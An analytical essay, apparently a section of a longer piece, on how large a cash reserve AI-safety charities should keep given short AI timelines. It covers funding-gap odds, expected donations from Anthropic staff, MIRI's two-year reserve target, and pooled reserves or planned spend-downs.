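Their short-timelines case is out of date. A 2030 median was seven or eight years away when they wrote, which implies an annual hazard rate, h, of about 0.09. Metaculus's current forecast implies nearly twice that, so a rerun with today's forecasts would probably give higher spending rates than those they published for the 2040 and 2050 medians. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes an earlier donor model whose spending rate never went above 5% a year, even with an aggressive timeline, though its author said the model wasn't correct.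 The two models address nearly the same question but their results differ by a factor of seven, so they are weak grounds for any particular percentage.

One critic of Cook and Corlouer's model objected that it assumes a single funder, when a funder who controls only part of the money has to consider that others may spend less if it spends more. The critic also thought the model had mistakes large enough to make its percentages unreliable, including one in how it valued money spent after a warning that AGI was near. The reply accepted that the single-funder assumption was open to criticism, but argued that funders who all want to prevent a catastrophe behave enough like a single funder to justify it. It added that the error about late spending didn't affect the main results, which assume no such warning.

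A funder's rule about savings can matter as much to a charity's reserves as when transformative AI arrives. If the funder renews its grant every year and deducts savings each time, the yearly cost of holding a month of reserves rises by 1. In the slow-AI case, that raises the cost from 0.06 to 1.06, and no reserve is worth holding. If the funder renews every three years, the cost rises to about 0.39, and the reserve worth holding falls from 15 months to four.

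### Inputs nobody has measured

The return on savings is the only input that is easy to check. MIRI's investments earned roughly 9% a year on its average net assets from 2023 to 2025. Including the 2022 losses lowers that to about 3%, so 4% is a fair assumption.

The yearly fall in the value of delayed work (d) is much harder to estimate. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a dollar spent on influence bought 90% as much in 2017 as in 2015, and only 60% as much in 2022. That is a fall of about 8% a year, within the 5% to 10% range used above. But Cook, who chose the figures, said he spent as little as five minutes on some of them. He and Corlouer also guessed that influence fades by half in under three years, so influence bought later is more likely to last until AGI arrives. Subtracting this fading would make d about −0.17 and raise the fast-AI reserve from three months to 11. They thought research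 fades much more slowly, at about 3% a year. Forethought gives a reason to expect a positive d for slow work, since building an AI safety community in China, for example, will probably take a long time.

The 24 months of work lost on closure (K) is also a guess. The calculation allows only for closing or staying open, yet Redwood shrank sharply and survived. K also measures the loss to the group, which may be larger than the loss to the field. If staff quickly found jobs at other alignment groups and the field lost only 12 months of work, the reserve would fall to 11 months with slow AI and to nothing with fast AI. A funder would reasonably use the field's loss, but a director who has spent years building a team may prefer to use the group's.

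The yearly chance of a funding gap (p) and the length of gaps probably matter most, because doubling p adds about four months to the reserve when gaps average six months. FTX's collapse in 2022 and Good Ventures' withdrawal from several areas in 2024 were two shocks in about four years, but each hit only some groups, so a yearly chance anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 is plausible. Coefficient Giving could estimate both the chance and the length of gaps from its records of when each grant ended and when it paid the next one.

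## Arguments for and against large reserves under short timelines

A group deciding how much to save also has to judge whether researchers will join it, whether a windfall is coming, and whether it will do its best work in the next year or several years from now. Donors and directors argue about these questions far more than about the yearly chance of a funding gap. The newest argument against large reserves is that staff of the AI company Anthropic have promised more money than alignment groups could currently use. But most of that money can't be transferred before spring 2027, and some groups can't or won't accept it.

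### Spending early

*We need unhobbled donors* argues that safety work has long lead times. Young people are deciding now whether to work on AI capabilities, safety or policy, and they need time to learn the field before they can contribute. An institution may need years to earn the trust of policymakers, the press or AI companies, and money that arrives in 2028 is a poor substitute for those years. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* adds that funders learn from early grants which work deserves more funding.

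By holding its $3M reserve, the hypothetical charity gives up five extra researchers, whom it could employ for five years at $120,000 a year each. But if it hired them and its main funder left in the second year, those five would be out of work along with everyone else. How bad that would be depends on what the group produces. A published result stays useful after the researchers disperse, and a trained researcher can take a job elsewhere, but the trust of a dozen congressional offices mostly disappears with the organisation that earned it. The argument for early spending therefore supports a small reserve much more clearly at a theory group than at a group that advises governments.

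Some donors also think reserves are unnecessary because funders can replace money faster than a team can spend it. The hypothetical charity takes four months to spend $1M, while Manifund's regrantors can pay within days. Manifund suggests giving its regranting programme $100M as a quick way to spend more, a proposal it would benefit from. That is about 17 times what the platform gave out in 2025, and nobody knows whether it could spend that much well.

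Fast grantmaking, such as approving $10M in 12 days, also doesn't help a group that the funder isn't allowed to support. According to Lightcone Infrastructure, the staff who evaluate it at Coefficient Giving still think it is probably highly cost-effective but can't recommend a grant because of their funders' political and reputational limits. This is Lightcone's own account, and a charity would naturally prefer that explanation to a negative judgment of its work.

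### Gifts from AI company staff

In December 2025, Habryka estimated a chance of about 35% that Anthropic would go public in 2026. If it did so at its valuation of roughly $300B, he wouldn't have been surprised if its staff tried to give away over $5B a year by the end of 2026 and over $20B a year by the end of 2027. He expected only about half of that to be distributed, because programmes able to give away so much take time to set up and reasonable opportunities would run short.

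Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at about $1.5 trillion, five times the valuation Habryka had used. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out what the company, its staff and its founders have promised. The table values each promise at the closing price on 23 November, $87.64 a share.

| Source | Approximate value | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, owned by the company | $74B | No timetable yet |
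| Shares pledged by staff, with the company's match | $70B | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| The seven founders' pledges of 80% of their shares | $118B | In part from spring 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

The staff figure depends on an estimate by TechCrunch. Anthropic matches gifts by up to three to one. Even after staff are free to give, many of the shares will sit in donor-advised funds, which let donors take the tax deduction now and choose the charities later, with no yearly payout requirement. The founders' pledges aren't binding, and Anthropic calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its listing document.

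So far staff have had only small opportunities to sell. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6B of shares in February, and *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. The rest is locked up for up to 180 days, until about 17 May 2027. Habryka's guess for the end of 2026 was therefore probably at least six months too early, although the company is worth far more than he assumed. His figure for 2027 no longer looks high. If staff and the company give away half of the $20B, that would be about a seventh of what the table shows for them.

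Other forecasts were much lower. Manifold's *how much Anthropic money will have been donated to charity?*, a prediction market, put the median at about $3B in total by the end of 2030, with an 18% chance of less than $100M. The market was thin and these figures date from May, before the listing, so they deserve little weight against later events. Past behaviour is a better reason for caution. The historian Benjamin Soskis says in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes, though he expects donors from AI companies to feel more urgency. Anthropic's share price is also volatile. The shares opened at $111.50, closed 21% lower two sessions later, and were below the $83 offer price by 24 November, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*.

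If 5% of the staff pledges and match went to AI safety over five years (both figures are assumptions), the field would receive $700M a year, more than all the funders in *AI safety funder bulletin* gave in total in 2025.

Money from Anthropic shareholders wouldn't reach every group. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and that in practice it has been stricter than that. Transformer also thinks MIRI and PauseAI, which campaign to halt the race, are unlikely to get much. Moskovitz, an early Anthropic investor, gave MIRI $10M, which counts against that prediction. But he may not be typical of people who still hold shares, because he and his wife moved their stake into a nonprofit last year to avoid profiting from it.

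For groups that can take the money, its likely arrival changes how much they should hold in reserve over time. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project, argued in late 2025 that donors who expect much more funding next year should give now, while each dollar makes more difference. The same applies to a charity's savings, since a dollar kept until 2028 may make less difference once billions more are available. But the charity has to last until the money arrives. Staff who are free to sell in May still have to choose recipients and send the money, so a group with no relationship with them should probably not count on anything before late 2027. In December 2026, that means having about a year of reserves or other donors to cover the wait.

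A windfall can also reduce the number of months a charity's reserve covers, if the charity uses the money to expand. According to *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff*, many donors now look for groups that could absorb two to three times more funding next year. If the hypothetical charity tripled its budget to $9M, its 12-month reserve of $3M would last four months. It would also have three times as many salaries to cover if a donor's shares collapsed.

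### Researchers who have to move

Many directors believe that good researchers won't leave a secure job, or move to another city, for a group with six months of money. This belief is hard to test because nobody publishes candidates' reasons for turning down offers. Open Philanthropy accepted a version of this argument in its five-year grant to a new policy centre, and MIRI gives the same reason for its two-year reserve target.

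Short timelines somewhat weaken the argument that large reserves help with hiring. A researcher who expects AI to transform the job market by 2029 has less reason to care whether an employer will exist in 2031. The researcher still risks moving a family and losing the job within a year, but a charity can cover that risk without a large general reserve, for example by promising each new hire six months of pay if it closes. At the assumed cost of $120,000 a year, that promise requires $60,000 per hire, or $180,000 for three, while a three-month reserve for the whole charity requires $750,000. The charity would have to keep the money in a separate account for the promise to be credible. The promise wouldn't satisfy someone who wants a guarantee that a three-year project will be finished. Only a long grant or a large reserve can come close to that.

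### Independence

A group that criticises its donors, or the companies that made them rich, has reason to fear losing those donors over a single report. If it has three weeks of money, it also can't afford to refuse a gift that comes with awkward ties. METR can refuse money only because it can pay its staff from other sources.

Conflicts of interest over funding are about to become common. Anthropic's policy on managing AI risk calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's latest revision, has noted that Anthropic's employees could be a major source of donations to the kinds of nonprofits that might do these reviews. An EA Forum commenter cited by Transformer fears that groups that depend on these donations could come to look like a lobbying arm for Anthropic's shareholders.

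A reserve protects a group from donor pressure mainly because a donor can't take back an ordinary gift. MIRI could spend Moskovitz's $10M over four years and disagree with him throughout. If he had offered $2.5M a year, he could have stopped at any time, and MIRI's staff would have known it. The drawback, as with MIRI's change of strategy, is that a reserve also shields a group from donors' good judgement. The case for that protection is much stronger for an evaluator than for a group whose main risk is that its research isn't very good.

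### Saving for the last year or two

Another argument for holding money is that spending may be most valuable just before or during the arrival of transformative AI. Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue this for large donors in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast episode about early-stage work. They think a donor who takes transformative AI seriously could see investments grow 10 to 100 times. They also expect AI systems to do the work of researchers eventually, so a donor could buy more research without waiting to hire people. On that view, most philanthropic money should be spent while AI progress is fastest, and AGI isn't a deadline for spending. MacAskill's draft suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of their current budget by the end of 2029.

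Manifund thinks the figure should be 30% to 50%. Much of the disagreement is about what other donors will do. Manifund imagines a donor who could give $1B this year, supplying half of all philanthropic funding, or wait until the $1B has grown to $10B. By then, other donors who also hold AI shares would be giving $1 trillion a year, and the $10B would be 1% of the total.

Those numbers exaggerate the problem because they start from $100B a year of new giving, a rate at which donors would use up everything in the table above in less than three years. KSL quotes a lower estimate of at least $37B a year across the leading US AI firms. If that also grew tenfold, the patient donor's $10B would be almost 3% of the total, still far below half. This comparison of shares matters only if a donor's influence depends on their share of the money. If AI labour lets every extra dollar buy more safety research,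 the total matters more than the share, and MacAskill's argument holds.

Manifund also objects that a donor who waits and then hands hundreds of billions of dollars to AI systems has already let AI take over. A commenter under *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* quotes Zvi Mowshowitz as saying that by the time late money arrives, people will be dead, the contest will be lost, or victory will be near and funding plentiful. Another commenter, on the EA Forum copy, says the dispute comes from a difference in values. On this account, MacAskill cares more than Mowshowitz about steering the outcome because he thinks some futures in which humanity survives are enormously better than others, and there may be more chances to steer it later.

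Little of this applies to a charity's reserve. Forethought says that the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, and a lab with $3M is small. To earn the returns that make waiting attractive, the lab would have to invest its payroll money in AI shares, which could fall at the same time as its donors' wealth. Forethought itself planned to have about six months of funding left at the end of 2026 if it raised its full funding request, so it wasn't planning a large reserve despite its researchers' argument about billionaires.

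MacAskill worries that the argument for late spending fails if good philanthropy depends on real-world experience that AI labour can't speed up. If it does, donors who want to spend heavily in the last year will need organisations that are already experienced, and a lab that closed in 2027 because it lacked six months' funding won't be available. The argument for late spending therefore supports a reserve large enough to keep a good team together, while donors hold the money for expansion until the team needs it.

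Forethought has also questioned whether worlds with short timelines offer more influence than worlds with long ones. It distinguishes how likely each timeline is from how much good a given strategy would do under it. A lab that spends everything by 2028 is betting both that timelines are short and that its money does the most good if they are. If advanced AI doesn't arrive until 2036, the lab would have to start again from nothing in a period that might have mattered just as much.

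### Is MIRI inconsistent?

MIRI's leaders think that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, and MIRI aims to hold two years of expenses in reserve. Any money unspent when a catastrophe happens would be useless, so a critic could fairly ask why MIRI isn't spending it now.

Part of the answer is that even a high risk of extinction over ten years leaves a good chance of surviving the first two. If the chance of extinction within a decade is 50%, with the same risk each year, MIRI has an 87% chance of still being there to spend its reserve after two years. If the chance is 90%, that figure falls to 63%. Those odds would weigh heavily against a two-year reserve, and the calculation above can justify one only on unusual assumptions about funding gaps, but they don't make holding one absurd.

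MIRI is also trying to delay AGI. Its governance team has drafted an international agreement to halt the AI race and studies how governments could monitor AI chips. If governments adopted something like it, verification would continue for years, and MIRI would have good reason to exist in 2035. So a reserve is most useful to MIRI if it succeeds in delaying AGI, which isn't true of a lab whose research has to be finished before AGI arrives. Mowshowitz's point weakens this argument, because MIRI could presumably raise money easily if it had persuaded governments to halt AI.

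In its appeal to donors, MIRI said that the next few years may be an especially important window of opportunity. If so, a dollar spent in 2026 should be worth clearly more than one spent in 2028, yet the appeal's $6M goal was mainly to restore MIRI's reserve. MIRI could answer that it can't hire well without the reserve.

After the gifts of early 2026, MIRI had about $26.3M, enough to spend $13M a year and still meet its two-year reserve target, compared with a median budget of $8M. Holding two years of reserves while warning of disaster is defensible. But if MIRI kept spending $8M a year and left the extra $10M unused, that would be hard to reconcile with its own account of how little time is left. Its audited accounts for 2026 will show whether it increased its spending.

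### Who should hold the reserve

Most groups don't need their reserve in any given year, so each one saving separately ties up a lot of money. Suppose ten groups each have a 20% chance every year of needing six months of money. If each holds its own six months, the field sets aside 60 months of expenses, or $15M at $250,000 a month. A shared pool could be much smaller, because all ten will hardly ever need help in the same year. The number needing it follows a binomial distribution, and the chance that it is four or fewer is

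Σ (from k = 0 to 4) C(10, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(10−k) ≈ 0.97

A pool of 24 months, or $6M, would therefore meet every request in about 97% of years.

That result assumes the gaps are independent, but alignment groups share funders. The last column of the next table assumes that a large funder fails one year in ten. Each group has an 80% chance of a gap in that year and a 13.3% chance in each of the other nine, which still averages to 20%.

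| Size of pool | Cost | Years fully covered if gaps are independent | Years fully covered with a shared shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $3M | 68% | 78% |
| 24 months | $6M | 97% | 90% |
| 48 months | $12M | Almost 100% | 96% |
| 60 months | $15M | 100% | 100% |

The shared shock doubles the pool needed for the same protection, from 24 months to 48, and cuts the saving from $9M to $3M. In a year like 2022, eight groups would together ask for 48 months of funding, and a 24-month pool would cover only half of it.

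Any pool has other problems. In an average year, two of the ten groups would draw 12 months of money between them, so someone has to put $3M back each year. Groups that expect to lose their funding would be keenest to join, and members might try less hard to find new donors. Someone also has to decide whether a group lost its grant through bad luck or poor work. If the pool's managers decide case by case, their own opinions affect who gets money, so the pool doesn't protect groups with unpopular positions. A fixed rule, such as paying out whenever a funder has cut a grant by more than half, would protect those groups but would also keep some weak ones open.

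The source of a pool's money matters as much as its rules. Coefficient Giving could cheaply cover gaps caused by its own slow renewals, since it would only be paying early, but it can't insure its grantees against its own departure. A pool of Anthropic shares would lose value just when donors who hold the same shares cut back. The pool should therefore hold cash or short-term government bonds, ideally from donors whose wealth doesn't come from technology, though the field has few of them.

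If each group kept three months of its own reserves and the pool paid for the other three, the ten groups would need 30 months of reserves separately and 12 in the pool. This total of 42 months, or $10.5M, would give the same 97% coverage when gaps are independent. If a large funder failed, every group would still have its own three months.

### Arrangements short of a full reserve

No alignment funder seems to run a pool of this kind, but several existing practices serve part of the same purpose. The multi-year grants to FAR.AI, Redwood and Epoch AI are the most important, though few groups have one. Since each grant ends on a known date, it makes sense for a group to start saving while the grant still covers salaries.

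*Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* reports that some grantmakers have raised their budgets this year so that the jump in spending is less abrupt when the new money arrives. This gives new projects time to grow, but it leaves those grantmakers with less to fall back on if the money doesn't come.

Credit has been harder to get, as Lightcone found when it looked for a loan against its smaller building. Expected gifts from Anthropic staff would make worse security than a building, since a lender can't collect on a pledge that the donor may revoke. Donors have discussed a private substitute, in which someone with cash gives to a charity now on behalf of an Anthropic employee, who later gives the same amount to a cause the first donor picks. Neither side could enforce the deal, so they would have to trust each other through a period in which the employee may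 become very rich.

A planned spend-down fits short timelines most directly. Under Manifund's figure of 30% to 50% by the end of 2029, large donors would give away roughly 9% to 15% of their present budgets each year. No alignment charity seems to have published a similar plan for its own reserve. A charity could keep enough to pay staff through an orderly closure, say two months of expenses, and commit to spending the rest by a set date unless its forecasts lengthen. For the hypothetical charity with $3M, that would release $2.5M, enough to pay for about ten more researchers for two years. After those two years the charity would have only two months of money left, so the plan makes sense only for a board that either believes the short forecasts or has a funder's written promise for the years after.
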